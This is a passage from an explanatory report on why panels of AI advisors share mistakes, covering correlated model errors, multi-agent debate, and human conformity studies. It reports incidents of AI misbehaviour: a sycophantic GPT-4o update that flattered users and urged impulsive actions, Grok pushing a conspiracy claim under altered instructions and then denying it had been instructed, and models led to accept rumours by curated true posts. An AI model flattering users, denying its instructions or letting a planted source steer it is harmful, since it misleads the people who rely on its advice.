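A leader who distrusts personas can consult several models instead. Two models agree whenever both are right, so researchers usually measure their independence by taking only the questions both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong option. On a question with *k* options, two models that each picked a wrong option at random would match with probability 1/(*k* − 1).

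*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) applied this method to 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions on many subjects. Every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, most by a very wide margin.

Bradley also found that a single model can repeat a mistake almost every time. He took nine reading questions with three possible answers, removed the passages they referred to, and asked a version of GPT-4o each question 1,200 times. On three of the nine, the model gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. These answers were guesses, since the passages were missing, but someone who saw only the answers would have taken them as certain.

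Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some pairs agreed far more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the first leaderboard's questions, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

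Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A leader who replaces five mediocre models with five excellent ones will therefore hear fewer mistakes, but each mistake is more likely to come from several advisors at once.

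Chance is a weak baseline for these comparisons, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Test writers design some of them to catch people who half know the subject, so two students who have never met may choose the same one. That would make the models' agreement less surprising, but it wouldn't help the decision-maker, because an option that misleads every advisor is a common cause of their agreement, whether the problem comes from the models' training data or from the question itself.

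Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is flawed. Bradley examined the seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. On six of them, either the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. These questions are a tiny fraction of the test, and the key is usually right, but they show that near-unanimity against an official answer can be good evidence for the shared answer if the models have strong grounds for it.

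Kim and colleagues also studied a task closer to giving advice. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They then correlated the models' errors, meaning the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ones. They estimate a correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. By the formula for the effective number of advisors, five raters with that correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The true number of independent raters may be higher, because any quirk in the human ratings shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction and makes the models look more alike than they are.

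The researchers also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Good human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too. But if one employer's model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model probably will too.

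Shared mistakes also make a model less reliable at checking other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, because the key counted shared errors as correct. A judge model that compares advisors' reports, as in Microsoft's Model Council, might also accept errors it shares with the advisors.

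A leader choosing models for a panel would like to know in advance which ones fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of it in ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, and measured how different the models' texts were in two ways. One was difference in meaning. The other used a file compressor, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

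(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Two texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Some of that similarity comes only from the texts using the same characters equally often. To remove it, Tieman and Markou scrambled each text, repeated the calculation, and kept the part of the distance that the scrambled texts did not account for.

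They then compared these distances with the models' shared failures on ten unrelated tests. To correct for tempting wrong options, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. Pairs of models whose texts differed more by the compression measure failed together less often. After allowing for the models' abilities and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten tests. Difference in meaning alone barely predicted shared failures. Reading five differently argued memos therefore gives a leader little reason, by itself, to think the advisors would make different mistakes.

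A correlation of −0.22 is too weak a basis for choosing any particular pair with confidence, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether panels of distant models give better answers. Their correction also has a drawback for studying unanimity, because it treats the tendency of every model to favor the same option as part of chance, and that tendency is how a whole panel comes to agree on a wrong answer.

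### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models vote on professional legal questions, which law students and the project's legal team wrote and specialists reviewed. Fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access.

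When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't report how often this would happen by chance, which depends on how many models fail on each question. The answer with the most votes was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

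Majority voting did not improve on the best model, and the researchers conclude that it does not help. But nobody knew which model was best until they had marked the test. The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so following it would usually have been better than picking a model at random. A legal office with its own marked test could do better still by using the model that scored highest, because the models' ranking was fairly stable across areas of law. The minister, however, has no marked test of border closures and cannot choose a model this way.

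Correlation still greatly reduced the panel's accuracy. If fifteen models with an average accuracy of 75% had been independent, a majority of them would have been right on about 98% of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but that is a less useful comparison because a leader who sees fifteen answers cannot tell which is right.

When all fifteen models agreed on this test, they were usually right. All fifteen were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they had all chosen the same wrong option on each of those five, a unanimous answer would have been right 95% of the time. Most of the unanimous questions were presumably easy, as Sasahara and colleagues would expect. Unanimity helped to identify questions on which any one of the models would have been enough, but it was far less reliable than agreement among fifteen independent advisors, which would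 have made the answer nearly certain.

The models also failed together because of missing information and a flawed question, not only because they shared beliefs about the law. Some of the hardest questions referred to a resolution the models had not been given, and one depended on a court ruling issued after their training. One had an answer option that gave a percentage as thirty in words and ten in figures. Better models, or more of them, would not have made up for the missing resolution. The minister's panel would be in a similar position if the folder lacked the one report that mattered.

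Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, which put Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They infer that a model's ability matters more than its developer. But their measure included agreement on right answers, which accurate models are bound to share, so the finding is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than that of Kim and colleagues, who looked only at errors.

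### Advisors who read each other's answers

In the studies so far, except those on judging, each model answered alone. Many systems instead have the models discuss the question, in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. In a typical experiment, several copies of one model answer separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over a few rounds. The most common final answer counts as the group's. A decision-maker who sees only the last round may see unanimous answers and not learn that the models disagreed at first.

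Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading other answers from that of revising an answer. They ran groups of ten copies of small models on hard mathematics problems and hard university questions. Some groups debated for three rounds, while in others each copy revised its own answer for three rounds without seeing the rest. The table shows the share of questions the group got right and "agreement", the average share of copies that gave the most common answer.

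| Model and test | Accuracy, private revision | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, private revision | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, university | 66.7% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 41.0% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, university | 47.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 48.3% | 20.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
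| Ministral-3-8B, university | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |

Debate increased agreement among copies of Qwen and among copies of Llama without making either group more accurate. Llama's drop in accuracy was too small to be conclusive. On mathematics, debate among copies of Ministral caused confusion instead of agreement, and a copy that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others.

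On the university questions, copies of Qwen adopted the group's most common answer 85.5% of the time. That figure includes cases in which the most common answer was right, so it isn't an error rate. On mathematics, copies that saw only two other answers adopted the most common one almost as often (69.4% of the time) as copies that saw all nine (73.4%).

The design may have put debate at a disadvantage, because each copy saw only a shortened version of the others' reasoning, and the most confident answers came first. On mathematics, copies of Qwen that read reasoning about unrelated problems did better than copies that read reasoning about the problem at hand (63.2% against 58.8%). Much of debate's apparent benefit may therefore come from simply having another try.

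Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates among three copies of a model on MMLU-Pro questions and tracked both good and bad changes of answer. In 253 debates, the group began with a correct majority and ended with a wrong one. Nearly three-fifths of those reversals began in the first round of discussion.

In the 6,525 debates that used open models, however, skipping discussion and keeping the first majority would have lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. It would have prevented 251 of these losses but given up 804 cases in which discussion turned a wrong majority into a right one. Li and colleagues also found that how often models revise their answers is a poor guide to harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet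 lost 2.2%.

These results seem to contradict the previous ones because the studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared answers at the end of a debate with those at the beginning, and found the later answers more accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that debate was usually more accurate than a single first answer, but that private revision did at least as well as debate. Li and colleagues then compared debate with private revision on eleven combinations of a reasoning model and a test. Debate produced more right answers in all eleven, though in four of them the difference could have been chance. Much of debate's advantage may come from breaking ties. Across twelve multiple-choice settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when a tie counted as wrong. When a tie earned partial credit, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate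 to 0.4 points more accurate.

The number of members and how agreeable they are also matter. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one member was right. With two copies of Qwen3-32B, 63% of these debates on MMLU-Pro ended without every copy being right. With three copies, 32% did. The three-copy group's accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for a single copy, though voting alone could have produced some of that gain. The researchers also used prompts to make the debaters more or less agreeable. In debates without a judge, groups did worst when every member was highly agreeable and best when they combined agreeable members with stubborn ones.

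*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the group's vote before and after discussion to control for the effect of voting. With three copies of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of three tests. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points on each test, and three copies of the weaker Mistral-7B lost 9.2 points on general knowledge but gained 2.8 on school mathematics. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered accuracy in every group tested, though often by little.

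Discussion is thus most useful when the first majority is wrong and some member can give a reason the others can check, as in a calculation. A leader can't tell from the final answer whether this has happened. The first answers are more informative, because Li and colleagues found that disagreement among them was the best available warning that a correct majority would be lost. If the minister's advisors start split three to two and end unanimous, the minister should see both votes and the reasons two of them changed their answers.

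### From test questions to policy advice

Most of these measurements require an answer key, because researchers need to know which questions two models both got wrong before they can calculate how often their mistakes match. The figures for test questions also don't apply directly to advice. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, but a legal advisor who writes freely can be wrong in many more ways, so two mistaken memos may have little in common. When there are only two options, such as closing a border or leaving it open, two mistaken advisors necessarily agree, so all that matters is whether they tend to be mistaken on the same occasions.

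Skill at choosing an option also does not ensure good written advice. On the Colombian test, the best model scored 0.905 on multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.451 for correctness when it had to write its answer. Manrique and colleagues did not report how often the models' written answers were wrong in the same way.

*More Is Not More* reports the measurement closest to a policy discussion. In one part of the experiment, five personas of a model discussed each value-laden question for three rounds, with a neutral prompt that asked for neither agreement nor conflict. Giving them full biographies instead of no persona raised the number of opinion categories by only 15% in discussion, compared with 46% when personas answered alone. Yao attributes the difference to members converging once they could see each other's answers. Telling them to seek disagreement did not spread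 their opinions further, while telling them to agree brought their opinions closer together. Still, about half of the opinion categories that came up in discussion were absent from long interviews with the same personas, after allowing for sampling noise.

Yao did not record which course of action the personas would have recommended, so even this experiment doesn't show how often a panel would be unanimous on a real decision. The minister's staff could measure that without an answer key by giving the panel several versions of the folder, in which the outbreak is large or trivial and the crossing busy or almost unused, and counting how often the recommendation changes. If all five advisors favored closure in every version, their agreement on the real one would carry no information about the outbreak. The staff could also give the same folders to experienced officials and see whether they disagree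 on versions where the models agree. Neither test would settle how much weight the separated families deserve, but the minister might see from the officials' disagreements that the question was still open.

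## Incidents in which one cause moved every answer

AI products change after their release, often without notice, and a single change can shift every answer a product gives. In several public cases, the company has explained what it changed. Readers can work out from these explanations which AI advisors on a leader's panel would have changed their answers together.

### An altered instruction in Grok

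At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the hidden instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The topic was an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, which the country's government strongly denies.

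Users who asked Grok about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match got remarks about South African farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts that users posted examples and CNBC reproduced the behavior. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer on the same subject. She concluded that someone had hard-coded Grok's points because they were nearly identical each time, while chatbots usually vary their answers, Newsday (2025) reported. The remarks stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI explained the behavior nearly two days after the modification.

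Golbeck also thought that whoever wrote the instruction had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. If she is right, a more careful version would have affected only questions about South Africa, and people asking about baseball would have seen nothing unusual. When CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, it replied that no one had, so questioning the chatbot didn't expose the instruction either.

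xAI's statement limits the change to the bot on X. If the minister had put the border question to that bot in five different roles, all five personas would have worked under the altered instruction. Five personas running on the same Grok model in the ministry's own software, with the ministry's own instructions, would not have, and neither would a GPT or Claude advisor.

After the incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and to prevent employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later, an update accidentally restored some old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behavior to a few lines. One was an instruction to reflect the tone and context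 of the post Grok was answering, which made it reinforce leanings users had already expressed in the thread. An instruction can therefore produce unanimity without naming a conclusion. Five advisors all told to match the minister's tone might well endorse whatever plan the minister proposed.

In a statement quoted by NDTV, xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". Other products using the same model should therefore have been unaffected. KEYT reported that xAI froze the bot's account on X but left Grok available in a private tab, which fits that explanation without proving it.

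### A model that became too agreeable

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. During one stage of training, a model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

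ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem from user feedback and internal monitoring. It changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was complete about five days after the first release.

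OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. A leader whose advisors had just become more flattering might also mistake the change for an improvement.

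Every persona that ran on the updated model in ChatGPT would have become more agreeable at the same time. Unlike the Grok instruction, which pushed all users toward one subject, this update pushed each user toward their own opinion. A minister who planned to close the border and a rival who planned to keep it open could both have received unanimous support. OpenAI described the behavior but did not measure its effect on advice, so how often that would have happened is unknown. Advisors on the earlier version of GPT-4o, or on another developer's model, would not have changed. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair also suggests that two products running the same faulty model could flatter their users to different degrees because their instructions differed.

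Training meant for one persona can also change the others. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training it. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without that personality.

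Yet OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Someone comparing a Nerdy advisor with a plain one would have noticed how different they sounded and could easily have missed that both were drifting the same way. The habit also passed to a later model, GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but used these words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many examples of them in GPT-5.5's training data, and says this is because answers written by models were fed back into training. These findings concern a figure of speech, and a habit of recommending border closures might not spread so easily.

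### Two developers' models behind one website

On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that runs on both Gemini and Grok. The chatbot at first contradicted several of President Trump's claims, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began replying that it could not answer "political questions", as Weissert reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026). It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

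The change was uneven. The next morning the chatbot refused to tell one Axios reporter who had won in 2020, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had. By the afternoon the first reporter got the original answers again, according to Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. That same day the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, as The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) noted, although it refused to answer a CNN reporter who asked about inflation.

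The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* treats the change as deliberate. It found similarly worded refusals to questions about voter fraud, Medicaid and foreign aid, which suggests a shared instruction. But that instruction could have been there from the start, and the models could have applied it unevenly. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that such questions may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, that Gemini and Grok may handle them differently, and that some users may have received stored answers. The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated".

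If a new instruction did cause the refusals, it affected models from two developers at once, so a panel that mixed those models on the same site would not have been protected. A refusal is less misleading than a false answer when a citizen asks a single chatbot. On a leader's panel, a refusal could do more harm, because if the advisors who would have objected decline to comment, the remaining advisors all agree.

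### Five readers of one feed

Someone who can't change the models or their instructions may still be able to choose what the models read. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumors from six news events, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumor, they prepared a feed of social media posts that were each true but did not establish the rumor. Fourteen models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families each read the feeds in five separate runs, reporting their own conclusions before being asked about the rumor.

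Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumors more than 65% of the time. When the five runs were combined by majority vote, acceptance still ranged from 59.6% to 75.0% across groups of models. When another model acted as judge, with access to the original posts and the five reports, acceptance was still between 57.7% and 69.5%. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of the runs accepted the rumor after stating confidence of 0.8 or more in their first report.

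In the Sydney example, the posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people. Three of five runs and the judge accepted the claim that there were 13 hostages, though no post said that everyone counted was a hostage. Review helped in an example from a shooting in Ottawa, where the judge rejected a claim about the suspect's religion that four of five runs had accepted. The posts didn't support these claims, but the claims weren't necessarily false, so the acceptance rates measure poor reasoning from evidence rather than false belief.

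The five votes came from runs of one model, so they shared a model as well as a feed. Using different models would probably not have been enough to fix the problem. Suppose five models each accept 72% of the rumors, roughly the average in the study. They then cast an average of 3.6 votes for each rumor. A rumor can get at most two votes if the majority rejects it and at most five if the majority accepts it. The majority must therefore accept at least (3.6 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 53%, of the rumors, however the models' mistakes overlap.

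The minister's folder may be less dangerous than these feeds, which the researchers designed to mislead. For one event, acceptance fell from 77.0% to 26.8% when they prepared the feed with a much simpler procedure. Staff who carelessly assemble a one-sided folder would presumably mislead the advisors less often than a deliberate attacker would. But an attacker would need access only to a source the advisors read, not to the ministry's computers.

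### Who can steer the panel

Four kinds of people are in a position to move several of a leader's advisors at once, whether or not they mean to.

| Position | What they can change | Which advisors move together | Example | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A model's training | All that run on the new version | GPT-4o update | Accident, according to OpenAI |
| Vendor or operator of the product | The software around the models and the choice of models | All that run in the product, possibly on several developers' models | Grok on X, July 2025 | Accident, according to xAI |
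| Staff who write the instructions | Hidden instructions | All that receive those instructions | Grok on X, May 2025 | Deliberate but unauthorized, according to xAI |
| Whoever supplies the documents | Folders, feeds and search results | All that read them, whatever the model | Experiment by Hu and colleagues | Deliberate, in a test |

One company can hold several of these positions. xAI trains Grok, runs the bot on X and employs the people who write its instructions. America.gov belongs in the second or third row if someone changed it, but its operators have not confirmed that anyone did.

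The May 2025 change at xAI followed a similar one in February, when an employee told Grok to disregard sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. In both cases someone meant to alter the answers, but that doesn't establish that the company's leadership wanted it.

Publishing a product's instructions, as xAI began to do, exposes changes made by the people who write them. It would not have exposed the new reward signal in GPT-4o or an unsupported claim in a folder. It also does not cover instructions a customer adds, such as a line from the minister's aide.

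Accidents are also easier to notice than manipulation. The accidents at OpenAI and xAI affected large numbers of users, who could compare the answers they got. They also lasted only hours or days, so a question asked at a random time would seldom have been affected. Someone who wanted to deceive the minister would choose the day and the question, and only the minister would see the answers. Even a small chance of such deception limits how much confidence unanimity can justify.

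### The missing case

None of these incidents involved anyone using a deliberately controlled panel of AI advisors to mislead a head of government or a chief executive. Krafton's chief executive sought out ChatGPT himself, and nobody is known to have rigged its answers. The users of Grok and ChatGPT were mostly members of the public consulting a single chatbot, and Hu and colleagues had models, rather than people, make the final judgments. Human advisors have staged agreement for a ruler, as in the story of Zhao Gao, the Qin dynasty official who presented a deer at court and called it a horse, but that example involves human courtiers rather than AI.

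To document such a case, an investigator would need the panel's instructions and source documents from the time of the decision, and proof that someone had altered them to get a particular answer. The investigator would also have to show that the leader believed the advisors were independent and would otherwise have decided differently. The Grok and GPT-4o incidents provide the first kind of evidence, at least by the companies' own accounts, but none about what a leader believed on seeing every advisor agree.

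## Experiments on agreement among human sources

The second claim in the chain is that people take agreement as confirmation. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly by having people hear or read other people's opinions. Their results suggest how a leader might react to several AI advisors that all agree.

### Judging lines in company

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was so easy that people working alone made almost no mistakes. Each student sat with six to eight others who appeared to be fellow participants but were following Asch's instructions. Everyone answered aloud, and the real participant answered next to last. On certain trials, all of Asch's helpers gave the same wrong answer. The 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these trials, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen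 and Mader, 2023). Across 44 close replications, the average was 25%. In Asch's experiments, 76% of participants conformed at least once, according to *Group Behavior*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter.

*Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) points out that conformity can almost disappear when the majority is not unanimous, for example because one other person gives the right answer. Asch thought that a majority had to be unanimous to make its version of reality seem beyond dispute. This is a problem for a leader whose panel may have a hidden common cause, because a four-to-one vote can then justify more confidence than a unanimous one, by the earlier arithmetic, yet the line experiments suggest that people yield most readily to unanimity.

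Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 at the University of Bern with 202 students. Each sat with five helpers and answered fifth, after hearing four other answers, about as many as a small AI panel would give. The students went along with the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc. Of the traits measured, only openness to experience clearly predicted who would conform, and more open students conformed less. Intelligence and self-esteem were not reliable predictors.

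The same students then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the helpers' answers. When the helpers said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of students said so too, compared with 29% when the helpers said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap compares students under pressure to say yes with students under pressure to say no, so it overstates how far either group moved from what its members would have said alone. The students also gave each opinion only once, in front of the group, so some may have changed their minds while others may have only wanted to avoid arguing with strangers.

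### Seeming informed and standing apart

Students who changed their minds would be showing what Tsuchiya and Baba call informational conformity, and those who avoided an argument, normative conformity. A minister who reads five AI recommendations in private has little reason to fear the advisors' disapproval. If their unanimity sways the minister, it is probably mainly because they seem informed.

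In versions of the line experiment that come closer to this situation, participants sit in separate booths, see what they believe are the others' answers, and respond without the others finding out. Bond combined 125 experiments that used Asch's lines and found no general tendency for people to conform less in booths or when answering privately. In the five experiments that combined booths, private answers and a majority of three, the majority had a large average effect of about one standard deviation. Each additional member added only about 0.09 standard deviations.

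Asch concluded that three people were enough for the full effect, but Bond found that Asch's reports give inconsistent group sizes. One gives the largest majority as 16, and a reprint a year later gives it as 10 to 15.

In four experiments, participants sat with the group but answered privately, and larger majorities had less influence. Bond suggests that people may grow suspicious when many others unanimously contradict them, or may resist the pressure when their answers are private. Such suspicion would be sensible given the paradox of unanimity, but four experiments are weak evidence that people feel it. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that answering privately while everyone else speaks aloud may itself affect participants' answers.

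Opinions can also shift when people answer anonymously. In a 1955 study by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader describe, 19% of people answering alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Among people who first saw others agree, 58% did, although the answers were anonymous. The groups were small, with 40 and 50 people.

A leader has more at stake than a student judging lines and may take more care, but care may not reduce conformity when the question is hard. In a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, 90 people tried to identify men they had seen earlier, alongside two helpers who gave wrong answers. When the most accurate participants could win $20, conformity fell by about half on easy questions, to 15%, but rose on difficult ones. Franzen and Mader caution that the sample was small. The result makes sense, however, if people rely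 more on others when they badly want to be right and don't trust their own judgment, as a minister deciding whether to close a border would.

### One team or several advisors

The same advice can be more persuasive when it appears to come from more separate sources. In studies in the 1980s, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that several strong arguments persuaded people more when each came from a different speaker than when one speaker gave them all. The advantage shrank when the researchers described the speakers as a committee. Listeners seem to have thought harder about arguments they expected to reflect separate knowledge.

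David Wilder found a similar pattern in 1977. *Homogeneity of Jurors* (Wilder, 1978) describes the experiment, in which participants watched a videotape of people whose opinions differed from their own. The arguments were the same each time, but six people had the most influence when Wilder presented them as three pairs, less as two groups of three, and the least as one group of six.

In the 1978 study, 144 students read about a vaporizer that had set fire to a child's blanket, then listened to a recording of eight jurors who all blamed the mother. Every student heard the same recording. Wilder changed only the race (black or white) and type of job (white-collar or blue-collar) he attributed to the jurors. The students rated the mother's responsibility and the jurors' independence on scales from 1 to 12.

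| How Wilder described the eight jurors | Mother's responsibility | Jurors' independence |
|---|---|---|
| All in one category | 7.1 to 7.6 | 5.8 to 6.4 |
| Four in each of two categories | 8.6 to 9.1 | 7.3 to 8.2 |
| Two in each of four categories | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Persona prompts attach labels in much the same way. The minister's five personas, from epidemiologist to village mayor, attribute one model's conclusion to five occupations. If the minister reacted as Wilder's students did, these advisors would seem more independent and persuasive than five answers labeled with the model's name. That reaction is reasonable with real jurors, because a truck driver and an accountant have probably had different experiences, but the persona of the mayor has had no experiences that the persona of the general lacks. Presenting such a panel as one team would be more accurate and would probably make its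 agreement less impressive.

Wilder's second study suggests that agreeing with a group may also lead people to see its members as more independent. Thirty people watched a videotape of 16 jurors, and 18 of them sided with the jurors against the mother, compared with 8 of 30 people who had only read the case. Those who sided with the jurors rated them as more independent than the other viewers did (7.9 against 6.4). Perhaps the jurors were persuasive because they seemed independent, but people may also think better of a jury they already agree with. A leader who likes a panel's advice may likewise be quicker to believe that its members reached it separately.

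Dividing a group can also make it seem larger. In *Judging a Group by Sampling Members*, Hofmann and Windschitl (2008) had students read the opinions of 27 committee members one at a time. Fifteen members favored raising a park's fees for churchgoers and 12 opposed it. When all 12 opponents belonged to one church, students estimated their number at 11.6 on average. When the opponents belonged to three churches, the estimates for the three churches added up to 16.1, and students estimated the number of supporters at only 12.1. Hofmann and Windschitl attribute this to imperfect memory, which pulls the estimate for each category toward the average size of all the categories. Asking about each church separately may have inflated the totals. But in a second experiment, students also thought the committee leaned further toward the minority's view when the minority was divided, whether they gave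 that rating before or after estimating the numbers.

The effect matters more for large sets of simulated stakeholders than for panels of five advisors, which people are unlikely to miscount. In a large set, 40 personas split into shopkeepers, parents and farmers might seem to outnumber 50 listed as residents. Members of a small panel probably still come across as individuals. According to *Five (plus or minus one)*, people start to see a collection of individuals as a single group at about five members, and at a larger number if the members are diverse.

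### The illusion of consensus

In Wilder's studies, people had to guess from appearances whether the speakers were independent. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) showed participants directly whether several articles relied on the same source.

In the first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. Everyone read one article predicting that it would not. A baseline group also read one optimistic article. The other two groups each read four optimistic articles, which cited four different experts for one group and the same expert every time for the other. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve. Four experts raised the average rating 15 points above the baseline, and one expert cited four times raised it 13 points. Chance could easily have produced the difference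 between those two groups.

Four more experiments, each with another 240 people, tested possible explanations. The table shows how much four supporting articles raised the average rating above the baseline.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
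| 3. As in 1, but readers identified the sources before giving a rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| 4. As in 1, counting only readers who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| 5. News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

Readers in the first experiment could pick out the experts' names from a list afterwards, and the pattern held even among those who identified every source correctly, so inattention does not explain the result. But readers might have assumed that at least one of the four journalists had checked the expert's credentials. The second experiment therefore replaced the journalists with students, who had no expertise, and gave every supporting essay the same six facts. Repeating one source still worked almost as well as citing separate ones.

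In the third experiment, identifying the sources first made little difference on average. But when Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifth of ratings in each group, readers trusted the repeated source somewhat less than the separate ones. A repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

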